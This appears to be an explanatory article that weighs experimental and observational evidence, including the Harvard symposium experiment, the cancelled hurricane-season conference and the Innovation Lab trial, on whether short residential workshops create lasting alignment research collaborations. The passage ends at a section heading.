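# Whether short residential workshops create lasting alignment research collaborations

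## What counts as a lasting collaboration, and how could a workshop be shown to cause one?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It includes working out what happens inside trained models (interpretability), finding ways to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check (scalable oversight), and building tests for dangerous behaviour. Newcomers often arrive from machine learning, mathematics or computer science without knowing anyone in the field, which is one reason organisers run camps, schools and retreats. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* describes a school intended to reach such people and connect researchers with one another. FAR.AI, a research organisation that runs a series of alignment workshops, gives a different purpose in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, which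 is to help participants understand the risks of AI better and identify promising directions for research and coordination. An event can achieve either purpose without producing a collaboration.

### Kinds of event

Organisers use the words "camp", "school" and "workshop" loosely. Length, participants and purpose are a better guide than the name.

| Event | Usual length | Who takes part | Main purpose |
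|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshop | Two to five days | Active researchers, from a few dozen to about 200 | Discussing open problems, starting joint work |
| Summer school | A few days to two weeks | Students and researchers new to the subject | Teaching |
| Retreat | A weekend to a week | Members of one organisation, programme or community | Getting acquainted, planning |
| Project camp | A week to several months, sometimes online | Early-career people in small teams | Carrying out a first project |
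| Training programme | Several weeks or months, often full-time | Selected trainees with supervisors | Learning to do research |
| Local workshop series | An evening or a day, many times over | People who live or work near one another | Keeping a local group in contact |

A residential workshop is an event of a few days to about two weeks at which participants live and work in one place. Research workshops, summer schools and retreats often fit this definition. Project camps fit it only when the teams live together. Training programmes are too long to fit, and local workshop series don't fit because participants go home after each workshop.

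The boundary between a workshop and a conference is also blurred. In *A Workshop that Works*, a guide for first-time organisers, the physicists Yunes and Key (2018) describe a workshop as a meeting of perhaps fewer than a hundred experts, with few talks and long breaks, meant to get people collaborating. They recommend two or three days and consider four too long. By that standard, the two-day meeting FAR.AI describes in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, with keynote speakers and more than 200 people, partly resembles a conference. ILIAD, a gathering on the mathematical side of alignment, is called a conference, but its participants propose and lead the sessions. *Announcing ILIADIII Aeneid* describes the 2026 edition as a five-day event with 150 to 200 attendees.

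Summer schools have a more fixed format. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* advertises a four-day school in Prague that prioritises teaching over producing new results but includes time for networking and brainstorming projects.

### Three stages, and how researchers measure them

A team forms when two or more people agree to work together. Nobody keeps a register of these agreements, so researchers look for the earliest written record, which is usually a joint grant proposal. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues counted two scientists as collaborators if both were named on the same application. Grant records also include failed proposals, whereas rejected papers leave no public trace, so counting published papers favours the teams that did well. For this reason, Dahlander and McFarland (2013)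 analysed grant applications alongside papers in *Ties That Last*, which followed research partnerships at Stanford University over 15 years. The measure is limited because being named on an application commits a scientist to rather little.

Joint output is something the team finishes, whether a paper, a tool, a funded project or an organisation. The usual measure is the coauthored paper, because databases make papers easy to count. *Are researchers that collaborate more at the international level top performers?* (2018) uses this measure but acknowledges that some collaborations never lead to a publication and that coauthors have not always worked together. Laudel, in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists and concluded that about half of collaborations do not appear in formal channels, and that about a third are recognised only in the acknowledgements. Alignment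 researchers also release code and post results on web forums, so a search of journal databases would probably miss even more of their joint work.

A workshop has created a lasting collaboration only if people who met there are still producing joint work two or more years later and would not have done so without the workshop. Repeated coauthorship, the usual measure, tests only the first condition.

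A single joint paper is weak evidence of a lasting collaboration. *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers* (Petersen, 2015) defines the length of a collaboration as the span from the first joint paper to the last, counting both end years. For the 473 physicists and cell biologists studied, 60 to 80 percent of collaborations had a length of one year, so most partnerships that produce a paper end at about that point. The measure can also overstate how long people worked together, since two papers in 2018 and 2024 give a length of seven years even if the coauthors did nothing together in between.

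Chowdhary, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Team careers in science*, used a stricter test: they searched publication records for groups whose members had published together more often than chance would explain, and separated this stable core from coauthors who come and go. For cores of three people, an average of 4.6 years passed between the first paper by some of the members and the first paper by all three. A follow-up after two years can detect a persistent pair, but will often be too early to detect a larger team.

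Dahlander and McFarland found that belonging to the same research centre made a first collaboration at Stanford more likely, but not a repeat one. Exposure helps strangers start working together, but whether they continue seems to depend more on how the first project went. A week-long residential workshop mostly provides exposure, so its success at forming teams is a poor guide to whether they last, and the two stages should be assessed separately.

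Team formation is even weaker evidence of a lasting collaboration in project camps and training programmes, because working in a team is part of the programme. AI Safety Camp, for example, has participants form teams around pre-selected projects. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* describes a programme that matches participants into teams of three or four, who spend 13 weeks in London writing a paper with a supervisor. Everyone admitted gets a team, and most can expect to produce a draft. Whether teammates choose to work together again once nobody is arranging it for them is more informative.

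### Why a survey of attendees cannot settle the matter

Suppose that 40 people apply to a residential workshop. All of them have read the literature and want a career in alignment. The organisers admit 20. Two years later, 14 of the 20 (70 percent) work in the field, as do 11 of the 20 rejected applicants (55 percent). Most of the 14 credit the workshop in a survey, but the comparison suggests that many of them would have entered the field without it.

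This is the selection effect: a difference that arises because those who attend already differed from those who do not. It enters twice. People decide whether to apply, and then organisers decide whom to take. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations of social programmes, counts both as sources of what economists call selection bias. Jakiela (2025), in *Selection Bias*, a set of lecture slides, gives the arithmetic:

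difference between the groups = effect of the event on those who attended + selection bias

Selection bias is the difference there would have been between the two groups without the workshop. In the example, the observed difference is three people, 14 minus 11. If the organisers were good at spotting commitment, perhaps 13 of their 20 would have entered the field anyway, so the workshop accounts for one person and selection for two. If they favoured applicants who most needed help, perhaps only nine would have entered without the workshop, so it accounts for five people and the selection bias is minus two. The observed numbers are 14 and 11 in both cases.

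A survey of attendees provides less than this, because it includes the 14 but not the 11. Surveying more attendees would make the 70 percent more precise but would not help estimate the effect. Asking people whether they would have met their coauthor anyway doesn't help much either, because they have to guess at the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the event. Someone who remembers a good conversation over dinner can't know whether the two would otherwise have met at a conference three months later.

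It is harder to show that a workshop caused a collaboration than that it changed a career. Chowdhary and colleagues found that 75.8 percent of their persistent cores had all their members at one university. If two attendees from the same laboratory are still publishing together two years after a retreat, their shared laboratory is a more likely explanation than the retreat.

### Research designs that can separate cause from selection

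J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* describes the ideal test of a programme as measuring what happens to people who take part, then going back in time and measuring what happens to the same people without it. Since this is impossible, researchers need a second group to estimate what would have happened to the participants without the programme.

A randomised trial assigns people to the workshop by chance. The organisers of the invented workshop would invite 20 of the 40 people at random, so that the two groups differed only by chance and by the workshop. With 20 people in each group, the differences due to chance could still be large, but they would shrink with larger groups.

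A natural experiment is an unplanned event that splits similar people into groups almost at random. If organisers have to cancel a conference at the last minute, researchers can compare the people who had planned to meet there with people whose conference went ahead.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If attendees go from two joint papers a year to eight while similar non-attendees go from two to five, the workshop's estimated effect is six minus three, or three joint papers a year. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the workshop.

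Intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they attended. If five of the 20 lottery winners stay at home, researchers still count them as winners. People who drop out are probably busier or less committed than those who come, so removing them would reintroduce selection bias. Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer discuss this problem under the heading of imperfect compliance in a toolkit for running randomised evaluations.

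Where places cannot be assigned by lottery, evaluators often match each participant with a similar non-participant. The British government's guidance, *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, allows evaluators to treat a well-matched comparison group as if it had been chosen at random. J-PAL's *Why randomize?* is more sceptical, because matching assumes that the groups were already alike even in traits nobody can measure, and no one can test that assumption. The sceptical view looks right for alignment workshops. An evaluator can match applicants on degree, age and publications, but not on commitment, which no database records and which is the trait most likely to drive both attendance and later collaboration.

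Randomisation has its own weakness because attendees can pass some of the workshop's benefit to people who weren't selected. An attendee may introduce someone they met there to a friend who lost the draw, and those two may then write a paper together. J-PAL calls such effects spillovers. This one would make the workshop look less effective than it was, because some of its benefit would appear in the comparison group.

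### Why researchers count pairs

Because a collaboration involves at least two people, many researchers use the pair as their unit of analysis, meaning any two participants who could work together. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 190 pairs for 20 people and 435 for 30. Counting pairs also allows organisers to run a randomised trial without turning anyone away. They can assign rooms at random, then compare pairs who shared a room with pairs who didn't. This can show the effect of sharing a room, but not the effect of the whole workshop, because everyone attended.

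Any given pair of participants is unlikely to collaborate, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, while each person has time for only a few projects. Even if everyone at a 30-person workshop left with exactly one new partner from the event, only 15 of the 435 possible pairs, or 3.4 percent, would be collaborating. The same result at a 100-person event would be 50 of 4,950 pairs, or about 1 percent. Rates from events of different sizes therefore can't be compared without adjusting for size.

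Real collaboration rates are far lower. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that any two faculty members of Harvard Medical School have a 0.06 percent chance of publishing together in a given year. Dahlander and McFarland listed just over five million possible partnerships between newly hired Stanford faculty and their colleagues, and only a small fraction of them formed.

With rates this low, a large relative effect can mean very few people. If something about a workshop doubled a pair's chance of collaborating from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, a group of 30 could expect about 1.7 collaborating pairs instead of 0.9. No one could distinguish a difference of less than one pair from luck at a single event. Pooling several events helps, but less than one would expect from the number of pairs, because pairs overlap. One sociable participant in a group of 30 belongs to 29 of its 435 pairs, and a team of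 four counts as six collaborating pairs although it is one project. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent evidence will therefore report far too much certainty.

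## Does meeting in person lead researchers to start working together?

To find a collaborator, a researcher has to learn what other people are working on, what skills and equipment they have, whether they have time, and whether they would be pleasant to work with. Publication lists contain little of this information, and economists call the effort of gathering it search costs. If this effort keeps suitable partners from working together, even a short meeting should start collaborations that would not otherwise happen. If it doesn't, most people who collaborate after a meeting would have found each other anyway.

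### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau and colleagues tested this at Harvard Medical School, which has more than 11,000 faculty, including those at its affiliated hospitals and institutes. Administrators were about to offer $800,000 in grants for new clinical uses of medical imaging and wanted clinicians to meet imaging specialists. The administrators agreed to require applicants to attend an evening symposium.

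The symposium ran on three consecutive nights early in 2012. About 400 researchers took part, almost all of them on only one night. The organisers divided each night's participants at random among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. After a half-hour introduction, participants spent 90 minutes in their rooms. For the first 45 minutes, half of them stood beside their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Each poster described what the researcher wanted to find out, why it mattered, and what the project needed to succeed. Participants could mix with people from other rooms only during a 15-minute break in the middle.

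Afterwards the organisers sent everyone a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Someone from another room could therefore read the same poster and send an email, so comparing rooms measures the added effect of talking face to face. Applications were due about a month later, and each had to name at least two people.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28 percent) applied for a grant together. Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms, 33 (0.16 percent) did. Sharing a room thus raised the chance of a joint application by about 75 percent, though the absolute increase was tiny. At the lower rate, 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so the estimate depends on about eight additional pairs.

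With so few pairs, luck could account for much of the difference. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results. This is hard to reconcile with their main table, where the estimate is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. The standard error in that table implies a wider interval, from about −11 to +160 percent, which includes zero. Some versions of their analysis do reach the 5 percent level. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can start a collaboration, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

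The effect came almost entirely from people in the same specialty. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Pairs from different clinical areas applied together at a rate of about 0.14 percent whether or not they had shared a room. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that common ground may make it easier to turn a conversation into a plan, or that the drawbacks of changing specialty are too great for a good conversation to outweigh. If the same holds in alignment, an organiser who mixes interpretability researchers with people who study scalable oversight can expect few joint proposals between them within a month.

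Having neighbouring posters made no detectable difference. Neither did attending on the same night, which suggests that attending an event together does little unless people also talk about their work. But participants from different rooms shared only the introduction and a short break. The Harvard experiment included nothing like the days of shared meals and evenings at a residential workshop.

At these rates, a workshop of 30 people (435 pairs) would produce about 0.7 collaborating pairs without the conversations and 1.2 with them, so organisers would have to hold two workshops to create one additional pair. If pairs form independently of one another, about three workshops in ten would produce no collaborating pair even with the conversations, and about five in ten would produce none without them. An organiser who sees one new team form therefore can't tell whether the workshop caused it.

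These figures are not a forecast for a week-long alignment workshop. A week allows far more conversation than 90 minutes, which should raise the rate. But the Harvard researchers had funding to apply for, a deadline, and a rule against applying alone. They also worked in the same city, so a new pair could meet again the following week. At most alignment workshops, participants come from several countries and go home without a joint task, which should lower the rate.

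### Displacement

Sharing a room may change whom people work with without increasing the number of collaborations, an effect called displacement. Suppose a clinician has time for one application and would have written it with someone from another room, but meets an imaging specialist at a poster in their own room and applies with that person instead. The same-room group gains a pair and the different-room group loses one, so the gap between the groups widens while the total number of pairs stays the same.

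The Harvard results fit displacement as well as they fit a real increase:

| | Same-room pairs | Different-room pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Without the conversations, if they only added pairs | 11 | 33 | 44 |
| Without the conversations, if they only redirected people | 13 | 39 | 52 |

In the second row, the conversations created eight pairs. In the third row, they created none but moved six pairs from different rooms into the same room. Only the middle column of numbers could distinguish the two accounts, but nobody knows how many different-room pairs would have formed without the symposium.

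Boudreau and colleagues think that competition for partners played little part, because collaborations were rare and researchers could join as many applications as they liked. This is reasonable, but it overlooks the limits on researchers' time and the partners who were not at the symposium. Of the 224 applications, 148 named only one participant, who must have found a partner elsewhere. A comparison between rooms cannot detect whether participants replaced a colleague from their own laboratory with someone they met in the breakout room. That would raise the same-room rate and leave the different-room rate unchanged without producing more applications.

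Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events make science more productive, because researchers could have spent the time on other work. They found that reviewers gave similar quality scores to applications from same-room pairs and from other pairs.

When a new collaboration displaces an old one, the effect on alignment research depends on what the old one was about. If a machine learning researcher drops a project on advertising to work with someone from an alignment workshop, alignment research gains a team. If two people who already work on alignment swap partners, the number of teams stays the same, and the workshop has helped only if the new teams are better matched.

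### The same scientists six years later

A joint application is only the first stage, and most of the Harvard applicants didn't win a grant. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same scientists' publications from 2013 to 2018, leaving out 2012 to avoid counting work already under way. Participants had worn electronic badges that registered a conversation when two wearers faced each other at close range for at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same night.

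On average, sharing a room made no detectable difference to how many papers a pair published together. The estimated effect is 0.007 fewer papers per pair, with a 95 percent interval from 0.035 fewer to 0.021 more. The average pair published only 0.031 papers together in six years, so the interval includes everything from no joint papers to an increase of about two thirds. The follow-up therefore shows neither that the early gain in applications faded nor that it led to more papers.

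Lane and colleagues emphasise a different result, that scientists who talked and whose fields partly overlapped went on to publish about 1.2 more papers together. They used the random room assignment to isolate conversations that happened by chance. Directly comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't would have been misleading, because people who already know each other are more likely to talk. In effect, they divided the difference in papers between same-room and different-room pairs by the difference in how often those pairs talked. Sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points, and dividing by this makes both the difference in papers and its uncertainty nearly eight times larger.

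The interval for the estimate of 1.2 papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6, which includes zero. The estimate is also based on few pairs of scientists. Only 1.9 percent of pairs, or about 300, had partly overlapping fields, meaning, for example, that one scientist had proposed a project in both neurology and endocrinology and the other a project in neurology alone. Roughly 80 of those pairs had shared a room, so one or two prolific partnerships could produce such a result.

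Lane and colleagues found the opposite for pairs in exactly the same field. Those who talked published about one fewer paper together, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7 fewer. The direction may be right, but the size is implausible, because even same-field pairs averaged far less than one joint paper, so their average could not fall by one. The size probably reflects the multiplication by eight.

This reversal is odd because same-specialty pairs had gained the most in grant applications. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists find a familiar partner convenient when a deadline is near, but over several years prefer someone who knows something they don't. They also think that people in the same field may discover at a poster session that they are competitors. Both explanations are plausible, but so is chance, because one result depends on eight additional pairs and the other on a few dozen.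 Either finding is weak evidence for organisers to use when choosing roommates or seating plans.

In the follow-up, about 30 of the pairs with working badges had applied for a grant together. Those in the same field later published, on average, 3.7 more joint papers than pairs who had not applied together. A joint application therefore looks like a useful early sign of output. This does not show that getting people to apply together causes them to publish, since the pairs who chose to apply were probably better suited to begin with.

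### A meeting cancelled by a hurricane

A cancelled meeting can show the effect of a whole event, which the Harvard experiment could not. The American Political Science Association was due to open its annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, with about 3,000 presenters. As Hurricane Isaac approached, the association cancelled it with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme had already been published, so there is a record of who would have met.

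Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm* (2018), compared these people with participants in the association's three previous meetings. To account for changes that affected the whole discipline, they ran a difference-in-differences analysis, using as the unaffected group a second large political science conference held every year from 2009 to 2012. Their data covered 17,467 academics. They counted two participants as collaborating if they co-wrote a working paper that appeared one to three years after the meeting, or an article published in roughly the third or fourth year. They excluded pairs who had presented a paper together at the meeting, because they were already collaborating.

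The cancellation reduced the share of participants who later wrote with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 4.1 points. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) expresses this as a rise from 13.2 to 15.6 percent for people who attend a conference. The 15.6 percent is the average over all the meetings in the study, and the 13.2 percent is that average minus the estimated loss. The difference means that about one participant in 42 gained a collaborator they would not have had without the meeting. The article also reports that 76 papers went unwritten, but the 76 are pairs of collaborators.

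The losses were uneven:

| Later collaboration with another participant | Average share of participants | Estimated loss from the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 15.6% | 2.4 points |
| From the same institution | 5.8% | 0.9 points, not significant |
| From a different institution | 12.1% | 2.2 points |
| In the same broad theme of the programme | 4.9% | 2.5 points |
| In a different theme | 12.8% | 1.2 points, not significant |
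| An existing coauthor | 3.4% | 0.5 points, not significant |
| A new coauthor | 14.1% | 1.9 points |

People lost potential partners who worked on related subjects at other universities. This is consistent with meetings making partners easier to find, since people can find colleagues at their own university without a conference. Collaboration within themes fell by about half. However, when Campos and colleagues restrict the analysis to people who were certain to attend, such as chairs and sole authors, both this loss and the loss of new coauthors are smaller and no longer statistically significant. The loss of partners from other institutions holds in both analyses.

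Presenting in the same conference session made no detectable difference to whether researchers started working together, but sharing a room at Harvard did seem to help. This may be because people at a conference session mostly listen to talks, while those in the Harvard rooms had to discuss each other's projects.

The study has few obvious weaknesses as a natural experiment. A petition to boycott the New Orleans meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages could have changed who planned to come. But only 30 of the 1,109 signatories had registered, and Campos and colleagues found no sign that signatories had switched to the rival conference. The storm also disrupted the job interviews normally held alongside the meeting, which could have pushed young academics out of research, but their total output did not fall.

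Academics who were due to attend the cancelled meeting published about as many papers as would otherwise have been expected, and they found about as many new coauthors. They wrote slightly fewer papers with others on the programme and slightly more with people who were not on it. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but together they suggest that academics who missed the conference found coauthors elsewhere instead.

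The substitute partners seem to have been less suitable. When two people from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their article appeared in a journal ranked about five places lower on average, and was nine percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals. They were also more likely to work within existing circles, where a person's coauthors already write with one another. Campos and colleagues found no evidence that the conference would instead have improved papers by letting coauthors discuss them in person, since the cancellation did no more harm to papers with two authors due to attend than to papers with one. The meeting's main benefit was apparently that it helped people choose better partners. The cancellation also seems to have reduced citations to the papers due to be presented there.

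This is the most reliable evidence relevant to alignment workshops that an event as a whole can create collaborations. But the event was a four-day conference with thousands of participants, most of whom stayed in touch with their discipline in other ways and could meet at the next year's edition. Missing it probably mattered less to an established political scientist than missing a workshop would to a mathematician who knows nobody in alignment. On the other hand, a small workshop offers fewer potential partners. It is unknown which of these differences matters more.

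### A week at a Gordon Research Conference

The closest match to a residential workshop is the Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences. Between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, often sleeping in student dormitories and eating together. Everyone attends the same sessions, and the organisers set aside the afternoons for informal activities. Applicants submit an abstract, and a committee of researchers decides whom to admit.

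*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) uses the attendance lists of 15 such conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995. It matches the 1,254 attendees with about 2,000 biologists who had not attended but had published on the same topics and had similar experience and similar numbers of papers, collaborations and citations. It compares the two groups' publications over the five years before and the five years after each conference.

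Relative to the comparison group, joint papers with other attendees rose by 9.4 percent among people who had never published with anyone else at their conference, and by 19.5 percent among those who already had a coauthor there. Because many people had no joint papers, Chai and Freeman added one to each person's yearly count before calculating the change. For someone who would otherwise have written nothing with another attendee, a 9.4 percent rise therefore means about 0.09 of a joint paper a year, or about one paper for every two such people over five years.

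This would be a considerably larger effect than in the other studies, as one might expect from a whole week together. But it is also the least certain, because attendance did not depend on chance or a storm. Scientists who are looking for a collaborator are more likely to apply, and matching on publications does not control for this.

Chai and Freeman tried to account for the fact that attendees chose to attend. They predicted attendance from how far away people lived, how long they had been publishing, and how typical their research profile was of the conference, then used predicted rather than actual attendance to estimate the effect. This method works only if the three traits affect collaboration solely through attendance, which is doubtful. Career stage influences how people collaborate whether or not they go to conferences. So does geography, because biologists near New England, where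 most of the conferences took place, have many universities close by. Chai and Freeman acknowledge the problem with distance, and conclude that the conferences were partly a way for people to find collaborators they were already seeking, and not purely a cause of collaboration.

The timing is another reason to treat the 19.5 percent as weak evidence that a week together makes existing collaborations last. Chai and Freeman report that attendees with earlier ties and their matched counterparts collaborated at similar rates for the first three years of the ten-year period, after which attendees began to pull ahead. The gap seems to have started opening before the conference, which fell in the middle of the period. Colleagues whose joint work is going well may choose to attend together. The gap later narrowed as collaborations in both groups declined.

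This particular problem does not affect the estimate for new ties, because those attendees by definition had no joint papers beforehand. The estimate also agrees with the findings from Harvard and the cancelled meeting, which came from much stronger designs. A week in residence probably leads some strangers to publish together, although the true effect could well be smaller than estimated.

As in political science, total collaboration did not clearly increase. Attendees' collaborations with anyone, including people who were not at the conference, rose by 2.1 percent, which is not statistically significant. Chai and Freeman expected this, because a single week is unlikely to change how much someone collaborates overall. The result is consistent with displacement, but a few additional papers would also be hard to detect among all the others attendees wrote.

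Chai and Freeman found that junior scientists, defined as those within ten years of their first publication, wrote about 64 percent more papers with fellow attendees than senior scientists did, after adjusting for how much each scientist published and how many earlier ties they had. Their explanation is that established researchers already have large networks, while few people know what a newcomer can do before meeting them. Senior scientists were nevertheless more likely to attend.

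This is encouraging for alignment workshops, many of which admit mainly students and people changing fields. However, the comparison is between juniors and seniors who all attended, so it does not show how much of the difference the conference caused. Junior scientists may form more new collaborations wherever they go. A committee had also selected these juniors for the strength of their research, and they met senior biologists with laboratories and funding. At a workshop where nearly everyone is new to the field, a participant may meet plenty of willing partners but few who can supervise or fund a project.

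## Do teams formed during a residential week stay together?

Participants at a Gordon conference can choose whether to look for partners. Other organisers spend the whole week forming strangers into teams, each of which presents a research proposal on the last day. The best evidence on whether such teams stay together after the week ends comes from a randomised trial that Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) describe in *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*.

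### The Innovation Lab trial

An Innovation Lab is a five-day residential workshop at which researchers from many disciplines devise new projects on a set problem. Hawk and colleagues ran two Labs for early-career medical researchers from across the United States, one in November 2017 on opioid misuse and one in April 2018 on lasting lifestyle changes. They received 107 applications and removed 12 applicants who seemed unsuited to the format. They divided the remaining applicants for each Lab into two groups with a similar mix of disciplines, degrees, ages, sexes and ethnicities, then chose at random which group would attend. In total, 47 people received a place, and the other 48 carried on with their usual work as a control group.

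On the first day, participants got to know each other in pairs, then introduced their partners to the group. They began listing questions, relevant data and possible solutions, and continued on the second day. Invited speakers also gave short talks that day to broaden their thinking. On the third day, participants presented candidate projects on one-page posters. Everyone picked a first and a second choice to discuss, and preliminary teams then announced what they would work on. Until then, the facilitators had encouraged people to keep switching between ideas and partners so that nobody committed too early.

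The teams wrote their proposals on the fourth day and the morning of the fifth, in three rounds, each ending with a presentation and feedback from mentors and the other teams. On the fourth day, they typically worked late into the evening. Participants also ate all their meals together and had time for outings and sport. They had no lessons in collaboration because they were supposed to learn by doing it.

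The Lab worked as a way of forming teams. Of the 47 people with a place, 43 came, and they formed 12 teams. Seven teams applied for and received pilot grants of up to $3,000 or $4,000, depending on the year, to collect preliminary data or meet again. On the last day, 77 percent of those who answered a survey agreed that the Lab had met its goal of forming new collaborations across disciplines, and 85 percent said they would recommend a Lab to a colleague. Nobody recorded how many teams the control group formed in the same two weeks, but it was probably far fewer than 12.

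The later results were much less encouraging. Hawk and colleagues counted each person's coauthors in PubMed, a database of medical papers, over two 18-month periods, one ending three months before the Lab and the other beginning three months after it. The average number of coauthors rose by a similar amount in both groups.

Participants also became less positive about the Lab. A year later, their average rating was just below "agree" on whether they would recommend it, and just below "mildly agree" on whether it had formed new collaborations. Questionnaires on readiness to collaborate showed no clear benefit either, although both groups had scored close to the maximum before the Lab and had little room to improve.

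### The result on grant applications

The one result in the Labs' favour was that participants reported submitting significantly more grant applications than the control group in the year after the Lab. However, 40 people had not fully answered the question, and Hawk and colleagues counted missing answers as zero. This allowed an intention-to-treat analysis, but it recorded people who didn't respond as having submitted no applications, whether or not they had applied.

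One member of the control group had withdrawn and asked the researchers to delete their data, which left 47 people in each group. Of these, 22 in the control group and 18 in the Lab group lacked complete answers. If everyone in both groups had really submitted three applications, counting the missing answers as zero would give averages of 1.9 for the Lab group and 1.6 for the control group, even though the Lab had made no difference.

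Among the 54 people with complete answers, Lab participants averaged 3.4 applications and the control group 2.7. The difference is not statistically significant, and the standard errors imply a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 fewer applications to 2.0 more. A modest increase is plausible, but it may have little to do with the teams. The researchers asked participants to name their fellow applicants, but many skipped the question.

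Some participants may also have counted their team's request for a pilot grant, which the control group could not make. If every member of the seven successful teams did so, the Lab group's average would rise by about half an application.

### How much the trial could have missed

Hawk and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the coauthor result is that the Labs did not sustain the new collaborations. One of them works for KnowInnovation, the company that facilitated the Labs, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. They may well be right, but the number of coauthors is a poor measure of whether collaborations lasted.

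With so few participants, the researchers could reliably detect only a medium-sized effect, by convention about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). The Lab teams averaged three or four members, so if all 12 had published a paper, a typical participant would have gained two or three coauthors. That would be a medium effect only if the standard deviation were about five coauthors, and in medicine it is probably much larger. The researchers counted up to 25 authors per paper, so one big paper from someone's existing laboratory could add more coauthors than several Lab teams put together. They also found no difference between the groups when they counted at most ten authors per paper, but they might have missed even complete success by all 12 teams. If three teams had kept going and published, the average would have risen by only about 0.6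 coauthors per person.

Another problem is that the count included everyone a person published with, whether or not they had met at the Lab. It could therefore have missed new collaborations that replaced others, which may also be why the totals stayed flat at the political science meeting and the Gordon conferences.

A better test would have been to look for papers co-written by people who had attended the same Lab. Hawk and colleagues had already downloaded the author lists needed. The 47 people with places make 529 same-Lab pairs across the two Labs, which the researchers could have compared with pairs in the control group. They also did not report what became of the 12 teams after the pilot grants.

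The follow-up may also have been too short. A new medical team usually has to win funding and collect data before it can publish, and the count stopped 21 months after the Lab. The researchers simulated a later follow-up in which the growth in coauthors had doubled, and again found no difference. But growth was already similar in the two groups, so doubling it does little to account for papers that the Lab teams had yet to finish.

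Teams that work with existing data can publish sooner. *Workshop Report* (Balling et al., 2019) describes a week-long summer school on an island in a Bavarian lake, where 25 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers analysed public genetic data in teams of five. Each team had to submit a draft paper by midday on the last day and then answer reviewers' questions in person. Participants in an earlier edition kept working together for about another year and published six papers. There was no comparison group, the organisers had arranged a journal collection for the papers, and nobody reported whether any team wrote a second paper. Many alignment experiments also use existing models and data, so a 21-month follow-up would probably suit an alignment workshop better than it suited the Labs.

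The decline in ratings is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. By the end of the year, the participants themselves were unsure whether the Lab had formed new collaborations. Most of the 12 teams had probably stopped working together by then, though a few could have survived without affecting the averages. The six-year follow-up at Harvard found no detectable rise in joint papers, but it could also have missed a small effect.

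Hawk and colleagues suggest helping teams after the week is over. They propose that each team write a collaboration plan covering the difficulties that interdisciplinary teams tend to face. They also propose substantial funding specifically for the new teams, whose members are early in their careers and live far apart. KnowInnovation has since added daily sessions in which participants discuss how to use what they have learned in future collaborations, but nobody had formally evaluated the change when the trial was published.

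### A workshop without a control group

*Assessing the effectiveness of the one paleopathology workshop*, by Stamer, Apata Mamani and colleagues (2026), reaches a much more favourable conclusion about a shorter event. The workshop aimed to connect paleopathology, the study of disease in the past, with fields such as veterinary science and climate modelling. In August 2024, 35 researchers met for two days in Durham, England. The organisers divided them into five discussion groups based on interests they had given beforehand, and each group planned joint research.

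At the end of the workshop, 26 of the 30 people who answered a survey described new collaborations. A year later, 27 of 32 (84 percent) said they had formed new research collaborations because of the workshop. Senior and early-career researchers were about equally likely to say this. All 32 reported at least one result, counting conference talks and changes to their teaching. The evaluation lists eight continuing projects and concludes that the workshop had a sustained impact.

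The papers published by then are weaker evidence of new teams. Stamer and colleagues list three. Two are by the organisers, who were already working together before the workshop. The third is by a participant and two colleagues, one of whom had been publishing with that participant since 2017. Two manuscripts still in preparation may be better evidence, because each has several participants as authors.

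The evaluation has 36 authors, including the organisers and apparently many of the participants, so this one paper creates 630 pairs of coauthors. Anyone who later measures the workshop's success by counting coauthors will find a large increase, even if none of the research projects survives.

The Innovation Labs would also have looked successful by the same standards. An evaluator who followed only the people at the Labs could have reported 12 new teams, seven grants, satisfied participants and a rise in coauthors over the next 21 months. We know only from the control group that the number of coauthors would probably have risen anyway.

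The Durham workshop may have produced more lasting collaborations than the Labs did. Its participants were already interested in closely related questions, and more than half of them were senior researchers, who may find it easier to start a new project. But the surveys used different questions, so the results are hard to compare. Someone at Durham who had exchanged a few emails about a possible paper could reasonably report a new collaboration, whereas Lab participants could express lukewarm agreement. Stamer and colleagues plan another assessment after five years, which could show whether the projects lasted.

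### People who already work together

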